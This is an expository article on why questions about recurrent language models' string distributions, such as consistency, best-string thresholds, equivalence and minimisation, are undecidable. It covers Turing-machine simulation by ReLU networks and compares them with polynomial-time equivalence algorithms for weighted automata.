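# Undecidable questions about the probability distributions of recurrent language models

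## How a recurrent network assigns a probability to every string

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, where a token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a single character. Most models use the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. A recurrent neural network, or RNN, computes these probabilities from its hidden state, a fixed-size vector of numbers that it updates each time it reads a token. RNNs were the main type of model in neural language modelling and machine translation for much of the 2010s, until transformers replaced them. Because RNNs work step by step, they are easy to compare with the abstract machines of computability theory.

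A recurrent network is a finite list of numbers that determines the probability of infinitely many strings. Some questions concern all of those strings at once, such as whether their probabilities add up to one, or whether any string has a probability above one in a thousand. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2018) proved that for most questions of this sort, no algorithm exists that takes a network's list of numbers and returns the answer. Their theorems hold for very simple networks with a single layer.

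### The network, step by step

The network uses a finite alphabet of tokens and an end marker, written \$, whose prediction ends the string. The marker is also the start signal, so to process the string $s_1 s_2 \dots s_n$, the network first reads the marker as $s_0$ and then reads the $n$ tokens. The hidden state of a network with $N$ neurons consists of $N$ numbers. The parameters are a starting state $h_{-1}$, an $N \times N$ matrix $W$, a vector $W'_a$ for each symbol $a$ that the network can read, a matrix $E$ with one row for each symbol it can predict, and a vector $E'$ with one entry for each of those symbols. All parameter entries are rational numbers.

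On reading $s_t$ the network updates its state:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W h_{t-1} + W'_{s_t}\right)$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, acts on each entry of the vector separately. It leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by 0. From the new state the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and for the end marker:

$$z_t = E h_t + E'$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into the next-token distribution, here written $p_t$:

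$$p_t(a) = \frac{e^{z_t(a)}}{\sum_b e^{z_t(b)}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens and the end marker, so the values of $p_t$ add up to one. Finally, the network $R$ gives the string $s = s_1 \dots s_n$ the probability

$$R(s) = \prod_{t=0}^{n} p_t(s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_{n+1}$ is the end marker. For a two-token string this means three factors: the probability of the first token at the start, the probability of the second token after the first, and the probability that the text then stops. Without the last factor the product would be the string's prefix probability, the probability that a generated text begins with those two tokens, whatever follows. A function that gives every finite string a number in this way is a weighted language.

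The smallest example in the paper has one token, $a$, one neuron, and every parameter set to 0. Its state starts at 0 and stays there. Both logits, the one for $a$ and the one for the end marker, are therefore 0 at every step, and softmax gives each of them $e^0/(e^0+e^0) = 1/2$. To produce $a^n$, the string of $n$ copies of $a$, the network has to predict $a$ exactly $n$ times and then the end marker once:

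$$R(a^n) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 2^{-(n+1)}$$

The empty string has probability 1/2, $a$ has 1/4, $aa$ has 1/8, and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1. Tossing a fair coin, writing an $a$ for each head and stopping at the first tail gives the same distribution.

A state that changes can do more. One neuron with the update $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}+1)$ counts the tokens that the network has read. Chen and colleagues combine this counter with two neurons that hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-99)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-100)$ at step $t$. The difference between the two is 0 up to step 99 and 1 from step 100 onwards. The output weights use this difference to set the end marker's logit a fixed amount $M$ below the logit of $a$ up to step 99, and $M$ above it from then on. With $M = 10$, the network has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of stopping at any given step before step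 100, and it almost certainly stops at step 100. The string of a hundred $a$'s then has probability $(1+e^{-10})^{-101}$, or about 0.995. Someone checking the strings in order of length would compute a hundred tiny probabilities before reaching this one.

### Why no string has probability zero

Because the network's parameters are rational, every logit is finite, and $e$ raised to any finite power is greater than 0. Every next-token probability is therefore strictly between 0 and 1, and so is $R(s)$, which is a product of finitely many of them. Chen and colleagues consider this convenient, since builders of language models commonly smooth their distributions to remove zeros anyway.

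Every network of this kind gives every string X a positive probability, so the statement "this model never outputs X" is always false if taken literally. A guarantee can only be that the model never gives X a probability above some stated $c$. Current verification work on language models also bounds probabilities. *BEAVER* (2025) defines the verification problem as computing the total probability of the complete responses to a prompt that meet a stated condition. Its verifier computes lower and upper bounds on that total, and certifies the prompt as safe once the lower bound reaches a chosen threshold.

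Assigning a probability of exactly 0 requires changing the definition. Svete and Cotterell (2023) describe two ways to do this in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*. One is to allow a logit of minus infinity, which softmax maps to 0. The other is to replace softmax with a function such as sparsemax, which picks the probability vector nearest to the logit vector and can return exact zeros.

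### The questions

The hard questions are about all strings together. Finding the probability of one given string is routine, because we only have to run the network over it and multiply the probabilities from each step. The powers of $e$ in the softmax are mostly irrational, so a computer can only approximate them, but it can do so as closely as anyone likes. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) avoids this technicality by using powers of 2 instead.

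A network $R$ is *consistent* if the probabilities $R(s)$ of all finite strings add up to 1. They can add up to less, even though each next-token distribution adds up to 1. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give an example with one neuron, whose value at step $t$ is $t$, starting from 0. The logit of the only token $a$ equals this value, and the end marker's logit is always 0. The termination probability, the probability of the end marker at a given step, is then $1/(e^t+1)$, which is one half at the start, then about 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. It never reaches zero, but it falls so fast that all finite strings together have a probability of only about 0.702. With the remaining probability, about 0.298, the network writes $a$ forever. Du and colleagues use the newer word "tight" for a consistent model, as does the textbook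 *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), which defines a tight model as one that produces an infinite string with probability 0. Chen and colleagues asked about consistency for a practical reason. Researchers compare language models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts a sample of text, and the comparison is unfair if one of the models gives an unknown share of its probability to texts that never end.

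Given a network $R$ and a number $c$ between 0 and 1, the best string problem is to decide whether some string $s$ has $R(s) > c$. Chen and colleagues gave it this name because a translation system built on such a network should return the most probable string as its translation. They also pose two restricted versions, one in which $R$ is promised to be consistent and another that keeps this promise but considers only strings whose length is below a given polynomial in the size of the network. In the general version, a "no" answer is a strict safety guarantee because it rules out every string with a probability above $c$.

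The *equivalence* problem is to decide, given two networks $R$ and $R'$, whether $R(s) = R'(s)$ for every string $s$. Two networks can be equivalent even if they have different numbers of neurons and different weights.

The minimisation problem is to decide, given a network $R$ and a whole number $n$, whether an equivalent network with at most $n$ neurons exists. It drew interest because small devices such as mobile phones have little memory, so a smaller network that behaves identically would be useful on them.

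### What it means that no algorithm can answer

Proving that no algorithm answers a question requires an exact definition of an algorithm, and the usual one is the Turing machine. This imaginary device has a finite set of internal states, an unlimited tape divided into cells, and a head that stands over one cell at a time. A fixed table specifies, for each combination of state and symbol under the head, what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state the machine enters next. Mathematicians accept that for every step-by-step procedure, some Turing machine can compute the same thing.

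A yes-or-no question is decidable if some machine halts on every input with the correct answer, and undecidable otherwise. A single machine must handle every input, so an undecidable question can still have an answer, even a provable one, in any particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives the example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries nobody knew whether this machine would halt. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does, but the proof gives no general method for deciding whether other machines halt.

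The halting problem is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, present the standard proof that it is undecidable. Suppose that some procedure decided halting. Then one could write a program $q$ that takes a program $p$ as input and uses the procedure to determine whether $p$ halts when given itself as input. If $p$ halts, $q$ loops forever; if not, $q$ halts at once. When given itself as input, $q$ therefore halts exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

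A question is semi-decidable when some algorithm always confirms a "yes" but may run forever on a "no". The halting problem is semi-decidable because one can run the program and wait for it to halt, though if it never does, the wait never reveals this. No algorithm can reliably confirm that a program runs forever, because alternating between that algorithm and running the program would decide the halting problem, which is undecidable. The threshold question for networks has the same asymmetry. If some string has a probability above $c$, a search through all strings will eventually reach it, and a close enough approximation of its probability will show that it exceeds $c$. If the search has found no such string so far, one may still exist.

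Nobody has to repeat the self-referential argument for each new question, because undecidability carries over by reduction, a computable translation that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Hamkins and Nenu give the small example of the printing problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever print a certain symbol, say a star. Any program $p$ and input $x$ can be turned into a new program that runs $p$ on $x$ but prints some other symbol wherever $p$ would print a star. If $p$ is about to halt, the new program first prints a star. The new program therefore prints a star exactly if $p$ halts on $x$. An algorithm for the printing problem would also decide the halting problem, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

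To show that printing is hard, one translates halting into printing. One can also translate printing into halting, by changing a program so that it halts as soon as it prints a star and loops forever if it would otherwise have stopped without printing one, but this shows only that printing is no harder than halting. The printing problem came first. According to Hamkins and Nenu, Alan Turing proved it undecidable in a 1936 paper that never mentions halting; Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument about halting in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

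Chen and colleagues' proofs follow the same plan as the star example. From an arbitrary program, they build a network whose probabilities depend on whether the program halts. This is possible because networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, as Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*. The threshold question also resembles an older undecidable problem. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) recounts, no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic automaton, a finite-state machine with random transitions, accepts some word with a probability above a given cut-point.

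### What the theorems idealise

The theorems assume that the network calculates with exact rational numbers of any length. This lets a single neuron store everything the network has read, by a method that Chen and colleagues take from Siegelmann and Sontag. For an alphabet of two tokens, the end marker can have the code 0, $a$ the code 1 and $b$ the code 2. At each step the neuron multiplies its value by 3 and adds the code of the new token. Over the string $abba$ it takes the values 1, 5, 17 and 52, and 52 written in base 3 is 1221, which is the sequence of codes for $abba$. Each further token adds a digit, so no fixed number of digits suffices for all strings. The hidden state therefore has to grow, but the weights can stay short, because the constructions in the proofs need only rational numbers of small precision as parameters.

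The other assumption is that strings may be of any length. This matters because the network makes exactly one update per token, so simulating a computation of a million steps takes a string of about a million tokens. Both assumptions depart from practice, and Marzouk and de la Higuera report that a line of later research set the classical model aside as "unrealistic" and studied networks with bounded memory. Svete and Cotterell point out that numbers on a real computer have a fixed precision, so the hidden state can take only finitely many values and every deployed recurrent language model is a finite-state machine, though one with a very large number of states.

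## How a halting computation is built into next-token probabilities

All four undecidability proofs in Chen and colleagues' paper, for consistency, the best string, equivalence and minimisation, use the same component. It is a network that carries out the steps of a chosen Turing machine while it reads text, and two of its neurons show when the machine halts. Most of the design comes from Siegelmann and Sontag, whose neurons use a different activation function from ReLU. Theirs cuts a number off at both ends:

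$$\mathrm{clip}(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v < 0 \\ v & \text{if } 0 \le v \le 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } v > 1 \end{cases}$$

Each neuron in such a network holds a value between 0 and 1. A Turing machine's tape has no fixed length, so one such value must be able to store text of any length.

### A stack in a single number

A stack is a list that changes only at one end, the top, where a push adds a symbol and a pop removes one. Siegelmann and Sontag store a stack of zeros and ones as a fraction in base 4. The bit 0 becomes the digit 1, the bit 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack comes first after the point. An empty stack is the number 0. A stack with a 0 on top of a 1 is 0.13 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

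To push a bit $b$ onto a stack with value $q$, the network shifts all the digits one place to the right and puts the new digit in front. A pop reverses this, with $b$ now standing for the bit on top:

$$\text{push: } q \mapsto \tfrac{1}{4}q + \tfrac{2b+1}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{pop: } q \mapsto 4q - (2b+1)$$

Pushing a 0 onto the stack above gives 7/64 + 1/4 = 23/64, or 0.113 in base 4. Popping it gives 4 · 23/64 − 1 = 7/16. Both operations only multiply values by constants and add the results, as a neuron does with its inputs.

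The network also reads the stack by computing $\mathrm{clip}(4q-2)$, which is 1 exactly when the top bit is 1, and $\mathrm{clip}(4q)$, which is 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other. These tests work because the code leaves out the digits 0 and 2. A stack with a 0 on top has a value of at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, while a stack with a 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4. No stack has a value in the gap between these ranges, where $\mathrm{clip}(4q-2)$ would return a fraction. Ordinary binary notation has no such gap. The numbers 0.0111…1 and 0.1 have different first digits but can be arbitrarily close, so a continuous function with fixed weights cannot always separate them.

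The sloping part of the clip function, between 0 and 1, is essential. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that if each neuron applied a hard threshold and returned only 0 or 1, the network could only simulate a finite automaton.

### Two stacks make a tape

A single stack gives access only to its top, whereas a Turing machine can return to any cell of its tape. Two stacks solve this by holding the tape to the left of the head in one and the tape to the right in the other, each with the nearest cell on top.

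Suppose the tape reads 1 0 1 1 0 and the head is over the middle cell. The left stack has a 0 on top of a 1, so its value is 7/16. The right stack has a 1 on top of a 0, so its value is 13/16. The machine's internal state can include the symbol under the head, here a 1. If the machine writes a 0 and moves right, the network pushes the 0 onto the left stack, whose value becomes 23/64, and pops the 1 from the right stack, whose value becomes 4 · 13/16 − 3 = 1/4. The popped 1 is now the symbol under the head. When the machine moves left, the stacks exchange roles.

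The machine's table of rules becomes a set of neurons called the finite control. Each internal state has its own neuron, which is 1 when the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise. A rule applies only when several conditions hold at once, such as the machine being in state 5 and the right stack having a 1 on top. For two conditions $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, the network can test whether both hold by computing $\mathrm{clip}(x+y-1)$, which is 1 only if both are 1.

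The network chooses the stack operation in a similar way. For each stack it computes four candidate values: the stack unchanged, with a 0 pushed, with a 1 pushed, and popped. Each candidate $r$ has a switch $c$, which is 1 if the rules call for that operation and 0 otherwise. The expression $\mathrm{clip}(r+c-1)$ equals $r$ when $c = 1$ and 0 when $c = 0$. Three of the four candidates therefore become 0, and the sum of all four is the new value of the stack. Pollack had conjectured that a universal network would need neurons that multiply their inputs together, and this construction refuted the conjecture.

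In the 1992 design, the network needs four updates to simulate one step of the machine, one each to read the stacks, test the conditions, compute the candidates and add them up. In *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Siegelmann (1993) reduced this to one update by spacing the digits further apart. For two stacks she uses base 40, with the digits 31 and 39. A reading that fails its test is then negative and at least three times as large in magnitude as any positive reading. A rule depends on at most four readings, so one failure cancels all the others, and the network can test its rules without first turning the readings into zeros and ones. In their 1995 journal article, Siegelmann and Sontag called this a simulation "in real time".

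The simulation speed is convenient but not necessary for undecidability. If the network needed four updates to simulate each step, it would register a halt after $T$ steps at about update $4T$, and the proofs would only need longer strings.

### The halting signal

Chen and colleagues needed the same machinery with ReLU neurons, and obtained it from a simple identity:

$$\mathrm{clip}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-1)$$

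For $v = -0.5$ both terms are 0. For $v = 0.4$ the difference is 0.4 − 0, and for $v = 1.7$ it is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. Each neuron of the original network therefore becomes two. The first receives the same weighted sum as the original neuron, and the second receives that sum minus 1. Wherever another neuron used the original neuron's value with weight $w$, it now uses the first of the pair with weight $w$ and the second with weight $-w$. The new network has twice as many neurons and behaves as before.

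The result is a corollary on which the rest of their undecidability proofs depend. For every deterministic Turing machine $M$ there is a ReLU network with the single token $a$ and two designated neurons, $n_1$ and $n_2$, such that

$$h_t(n_1) - h_t(n_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M \text{ halts after exactly } t \text{ steps} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $M$ starts on an empty tape. This difference is the halting signal. If $M$ runs forever, the signal is 0 at every step. Starting on an empty tape loses nothing, because a question about a particular input $x$ becomes a question about a machine that first writes $x$ on its tape and then goes to work.

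The version of the theorem in Siegelmann's dissertation fixes the halting neuron's value only up to the step at which $M$ halts. Adding a rule that moves the control from the halting state into a permanent idle state is enough to make that value return to 0 afterwards.

The output weights can pass the signal to the end marker's logit. Later proofs use this to make two otherwise identical models differ, to raise a model's total probability to one, and to raise a string's probability above a threshold.

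### The text as a clock

Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, which were not language models, receive their input over two lines. One carries the bits, and the other has the value 1 until the input ends, when it drops to 0. The network can then keep updating for as long as the computation takes before it produces its output. Chen and colleagues call this period "thinking" time.

A language model of this kind makes one update per token and stops computing at the end marker. It cannot read ten tokens and then compute for a million steps before assigning them a probability. The theorem that recurrent networks can compute whatever a Turing machine can therefore does not apply to these models without modification.

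The undecidability proofs still hold because the machine $M$ is encoded in the network's weights, so the network does not have to compute anything about the text. The text only determines how many steps $M$ runs. When the vocabulary has a single token $a$, the string $a^n$ carries no information except its length, and reading it runs $M$ for $n$ steps. If $M$ halts after $T$ steps, the halting signal appears while the network reads any string of at least $T$ tokens. Consistency, equivalence and the best string problem all concern strings of every length, so together these strings cover the whole run of $M$, however long it is.

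Softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, so every string has a positive probability. A change in the next-token distribution at step $T$ therefore always changes the model's distribution over strings, even if only by a minute amount. If the end marker could have probability 1 at some earlier step, the network's later computation would not affect any string's probability.

### How large and how precise the network must be

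Siegelmann's dissertation shows that the universal network with 886 neurons takes two updates for each machine step. Chen and colleagues report that an architecture with 886 hidden units can simulate any Turing machine at one step per update, but the abstract of the 1995 article gives the real-time simulation and the 886-neuron network as separate results. Siegelmann starts from a two-stack machine with 84 internal states that is universal, meaning it can run any program given to it as data. An intermediate network with two levels needs 870 neurons to simulate this machine, and input and output take another 16. For the final network, which has one level, her upper bound is 625 neurons per internal state for testing the rules alone, or more than 52,000 in total. The 1992 design, which took four updates per step, had 1,058 neurons. Siegelmann calls the estimate of 886 "very conservative", but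 proofs that use these networks don't need them to be small. Converting the networks to ReLU doubles each figure.

The undecidability proofs can use a separate network for each machine $M$, so they do not need a universal network. With a universal network, however, the weights stay fixed and the program to be simulated is stored in the starting state $h_{-1}$ as the contents of a stack. Each starting state then gives a different instance of the halting problem. Limiting the number of neurons would therefore not make the questions decidable, as long as the limit is high enough for a universal machine and the starting state can have any number of digits.

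*On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) lists unbounded precision among the requirements of the classical simulations. The stacks require it because each push adds one digit in the base-4 code, or two bits, so a stack may need $2T$ bits after $T$ steps. An ordinary double-precision number has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 symbols. Rounding would lose the symbols at the bottom of the stack, and every pop multiplies the rounding error by 4, so the machine would misread those symbols once they came to the top.

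Under any encoding, precision must grow with the length of the computation. A machine that halts after $T$ steps never returns to an earlier configuration, since it would then repeat itself forever. The network must therefore pass through at least $T$ different hidden states, which takes at least $\log_2 T$ bits across all neurons. If the number of bits were fixed, one could determine whether the signal would ever appear by running the network on a single repeated token until a hidden state recurred.

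### Machines that make random choices

The halting signal comes from a deterministic machine, and only one bit of its computation reaches the output. *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Nowak, Svete et al., 2023) compares recurrent models with probabilistic Turing machines to study which distributions over strings the models can represent. These machines choose at random between two rules at each step and write symbols on an output tape. A run of $n$ steps has probability $2^{-n}$, and a string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all halting runs that write it. Runs that never halt add nothing to any string's probability, so the string probabilities can sum to less than one, as they do for an inconsistent language model.

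A language model lacks extra time to compute between tokens, so Nowak and colleagues add an empty token, which they delete from the finished text. The network can emit any number of empty tokens between two visible ones, and it updates its state with each. Such networks can reproduce every probabilistic machine whose next move is determined by its internal state, the symbol under its head and the symbol it emits. Probabilistic Turing machines in general can represent every distribution that these networks can. In their introduction, Nowak and colleagues claim that the two classes match exactly, but they leave open whether this holds without a second kind of empty token.

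Without empty tokens, the network must emit one visible token per step. Nowak and colleagues show that it can still reproduce probabilistic machines that emit a symbol at every step and have at most one possible move for each symbol. These machines are strictly weaker than general probabilistic Turing machines. The result is a lower bound that Nowak and colleagues expect can be improved, and the exact power of ordinary recurrent language models remains open. They claim only that suitable weights exist, not that trained networks contain such mechanisms.

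Nowak and colleagues' output layer can assign probability 0 and any other rational probability, either by passing the numbers through unchanged or by applying softmax to their logarithms. In Chen and colleagues' networks, every logit is rational, so the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e$ raised to a rational power. Such a power is irrational unless the exponent is 0, so no two tokens can have probabilities in the exact ratio 2 to 1. Nowak and colleagues' correspondence with probabilistic machines therefore does not apply directly to the networks in the undecidability theorems, but the proofs of those theorems need only the deterministic simulation.

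## Whether two models define the same distribution

Adding the halting signal to the end marker's logit is enough to make equivalence undecidable. Chen and colleagues build the one-token network that simulates an arbitrary Turing machine $M$, fix the logit of $a$ at 0, and set the end marker's logit equal to the halting signal. While the signal is 0, softmax gives each of the two symbols a probability of 1/2. If $M$ never halts, the network therefore gives $a^n$ the probability $2^{-(n+1)}$, the same as the coin-tossing network with all parameters 0.

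If $M$ halts after $T$ steps, the end marker's logit is 1 at step $T$. The termination probability at that step is $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, and afterwards it returns to 1/2. This single change affects every string of at least $T$ tokens:

$$R(a^n) = 2^{-(n+1)} \cdot \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n < T \\ 2e/(e+1) \approx 1.46 & \text{if } n = T \\ 2/(e+1) \approx 0.54 & \text{if } n > T \end{cases}$$

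The network is thus equivalent to the coin-tossing network if and only if $M$ never halts. An algorithm that decides equivalence would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

One of the two networks is the same in every instance, so even deciding whether a given network matches this one very simple distribution is impossible in general. The problem remains undecidable when restricted to consistent networks. The termination probability is at least 1/2 at every step, so a text has at least $n$ tokens with probability at most $2^{-n}$, and both networks are consistent whether or not $M$ halts.

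The same network shows that minimisation is undecidable. A network with no hidden neurons has no state that changes between steps, so it gives the same next-token distribution every time. If $M$ never halts, the simulating network gives 1/2 and 1/2 at every step, and a network with no hidden neurons can replace it. If $M$ halts, the distribution changes at step $T$, and at least one hidden neuron is necessary. Deciding whether a network can be reduced to zero hidden neurons is therefore as hard as deciding whether $M$ runs forever.

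### Finding a difference and confirming sameness

Inequivalence is semi-decidable, by the same kind of search through all strings as for the threshold question. In round $k$, a program computes both networks' probabilities for the first $k$ strings to $k$ decimal places, with a bound on the error. If the networks differ on some string, some round will include that string with enough decimal places to separate the two values. If the program instead tried to separate the two values on one string before moving to the next, it could compute decimal places forever on a string whose two probabilities are equal.

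No program can confirm the equivalence of every pair of equivalent networks, just as none can confirm every case of a program running forever. A computer can list all the proofs in a formal system, so no sound system contains an equivalence proof for every such pair either.

The difference can also be extremely small. In the halting network, the two probabilities of a string differ most at $a^T$, by about $0.23 \cdot 2^{-T}$. For a machine that halts after 1,000 steps, this is about $2 \cdot 10^{-302}$.

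### Comparing two automata

For automata with ordinary numbers as weights, equivalence is easy. A weighted automaton with $n$ states consists of a row vector $\alpha$ of starting weights, an $n \times n$ matrix $P_a$ for each token $a$, and a column vector $\eta$ of final weights. It gives the string $s_1 \dots s_k$ the weight

$$A(s_1 \dots s_k) = \alpha \, P_{s_1} \cdots P_{s_k} \, \eta,$$

which is the sum of the weights of all paths through the automaton that spell out the string. Probabilistic automata are a special case. Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata*, credit the discovery that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide equivalence to Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, whose paper appeared in 1961, and to Tzeng (1992), in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for the Equivalence of Probabilistic Automata*.

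A small example shows how the algorithm works. The automaton $B$ has two states and one token $a$. It starts in state 1. In either state it stops with probability 1/2, and otherwise it writes an $a$ and moves to the other state. The automaton $C$ has a single state, in which it stops with probability 1/2 or writes an $a$ and stays. To compare them, one places them side by side in a single automaton with three states and gives the starting weight of $C$ a minus sign:

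$$\alpha = (1, 0, -1), \qquad P_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \eta = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

This automaton gives every string $s$ the weight $B(s) - C(s)$, so $B$ and $C$ are equivalent exactly if all its weights are 0. The algorithm multiplies the starting vector by $P_a$ again and again and checks each result against $\eta$:

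$$\begin{aligned} v_0 &= (1, 0, -1), & v_0\eta &= 0 \\ v_1 = v_0 P_a &= (0, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12), & v_1\eta &= 0 \\ v_2 = v_1 P_a &= (\tfrac14, 0, -\tfrac14) = \tfrac14 v_0 \end{aligned}$$

The third vector is a multiple of the first, so the algorithm can stop. Multiplying by a matrix preserves multiples, so $v_3$ is a quarter of $v_1$, $v_4$ is a quarter of $v_2$, and so on. All these vectors give 0 when multiplied by $\eta$, so two checks are enough to show that $B$ and $C$ agree on infinitely many strings.

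Suppose instead that $B$ stops with probability 3/4 in state 2. The corresponding entry of $\eta$ is then 3/4, and $v_1\eta$ is $3/8 - 1/4 = 1/8$. The algorithm has found a difference at the string $a$, which has probability 3/8 under $B$ and 1/4 under $C$.

With several tokens, the algorithm multiplies each vector by every token's matrix and keeps a result only if it is not a linear combination of vectors already kept. An $n$-dimensional space contains at most $n$ linearly independent vectors, and once a full round produces no new one, no later round can. Two automata with $n$ states in total therefore either agree on every string or differ on some string of at most $n-1$ tokens. *A polynomial time algorithm for the equivalence problem of weighted automata* (Fijalkow, 2019) describes a version that starts with the space of all final vectors that would give the empty string weight 0. It shrinks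 this space by requiring longer and longer strings to have weight 0 too, then checks whether $\eta$ is in the remaining space.

Kiefer and colleagues also describe a randomised test. For each length, it multiplies every token's matrix by a random whole number between 1 and $Kn$ and adds up the results, so that one product covers all strings of that length. Differences on separate strings can cancel in the sum, but the chance that the test misses a difference this way is at most $1/K$. In their case studies, the test ran faster than the deterministic algorithms.

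The same algebra also minimises automata. The procedure in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (2020) first reduces the automaton to the space spanned by its forward vectors, which are $\alpha$ multiplied by the matrices of any string. It then reduces the result to the space spanned by the backward vectors, which are the matrices of any string multiplied by $\eta$. For the original $B$, the forward vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac12)$ span two dimensions, so the first step changes nothing. The backward vectors $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and so on all lie on one line, so the second step leaves a single state. The smallest weighted automaton may have negative weights, and then it is no longer a probabilistic automaton.

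### The step that fails for a ReLU network

The algorithm could stop early because the matrices preserve linear combinations. If one vector is a linear combination of others, its successors are the same combination of their successors. ReLU does not preserve linear combinations. For example, a neuron with the update $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} - 1)$ maps 0 to 0 and 2 to 1. Since 1 is halfway between 0 and 2, a linear rule would map it to 1/2, but the neuron maps it to 0. The neuron's behaviour at 0 and 2 therefore does not determine its behaviour at 1. Softmax is another obstacle because it makes next-token probabilities a nonlinear function of the hidden state.

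The linear algorithm would give wrong answers for the halting network. A network with $N$ neurons has at most $N$ linearly independent hidden states, so the algorithm would stop after about $N$ steps and return that the network matches the coin, but the simulated machine could still halt at step one billion. No stopping point computed from $N$ and the size of the weights would be safe, because running the network up to that point would decide whether the machine halts.

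Fixed precision restores decidability, because it makes each network a finite automaton. If each network's hidden state has at most $b$ bits, each automaton has at most $2^b$ states. By Kiefer and colleagues' bound, if the two distributions differ, they differ on some string of fewer than $2^{b+1}$ tokens. For a hundred neurons with 16 bits each, this bound has 482 digits, so checking all strings up to that length is impossible in practice.

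Automata with a single stack lie in power between finite automata and the networks in the proofs, whose neurons hold two stacks. In 2018, Chen and colleagues listed equivalence for deterministic probabilistic automata with one stack as an open problem. Kiefer and colleagues solved a case in which each token determines whether the automaton pushes or pops, showing that equivalence is then as hard as deciding whether two arithmetic circuits define the same polynomial. Fast randomised algorithms can decide this, but whether a fast deterministic algorithm exists is a major open question.

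### What Griffiths proved

An automaton is deterministic if each string can take only one path through it. The algorithm above does not require this, so it also decides equivalence for nondeterministic automata whose weights are rational numbers, added and multiplied in the usual way. Chen and colleagues write that equivalence is decidable in polynomial time for deterministic weighted automata but undecidable for nondeterministic ones, and cite T. V. Griffiths for the second claim. That claim is wrong for automata with rational weights and ordinary arithmetic.

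Griffiths's theorem, from his 1968 paper *The unsolvability of the Equivalence Problem for Λ-Free nondeterministic generalized machines*, concerns machines that read one string and write another, now usually called transducers. Two such machines are equivalent if they can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. These machines have no numerical weights, and their outputs cannot be subtracted from one another, so there is no difference automaton to test for zero. A follow-up, *The Unsolvability of the Equivalence Problem for ε-Free NGSM's with Unary Input* (1978), deals with the case in which the input or output alphabet has only one symbol.

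Equivalence is undecidable for automata that give a string the weight of its best path instead of the sum over all paths, as Fijalkow notes and Kiefer and colleagues also note. This result is close to Chen and colleagues' sentence, but it is true. In these automata, a path's weight is the sum of its step weights, and the best path is the one with the smallest or largest total. Taking a minimum or maximum has no inverse, so subtraction is unavailable here too.

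The error does not affect Chen and colleagues' theorems about networks, but it changes the comparison with automata. The networks are hard to compare even though they are deterministic, while probabilistic automata are not, even when they are nondeterministic. The halting network differs from a finite automaton in having unlimited memory that it updates nonlinearly. Equality is also easier to decide than some other questions about automata. According to Kiefer and colleagues, no algorithm can decide whether one automaton gives every string at least as much weight as another.

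### A network against a one-state automaton

Marzouk and de la Higuera wanted to know how well a finite automaton can replace a trained network. Their first theorem is that no algorithm can decide whether a given ReLU network and a given deterministic probabilistic automaton are equivalent. In the proof, the automaton has a single state and implements the fair coin. The network is similar to the one Chen and colleagues used, but its halting signal raises the logit of $a$ instead of the logit of the end marker. With softmax in base 2, this increases the probability of $a$ from 1/2 to 2/3. Marzouk and de la Higuera also stated the theorem for consistent networks in a later talk, *Recurrent Neural Language Models and Weighted Automata* (2021).

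They conclude that no algorithm can compute any distance between a network and an automaton, because the distance is 0 exactly when the two are equivalent. This rules out computing the distance exactly, in a form that shows whether it is 0, but approximating it can still be possible. For two consistent models, an algorithm can add up the differences over more and more strings until the remaining strings have too little probability to matter at the desired accuracy.

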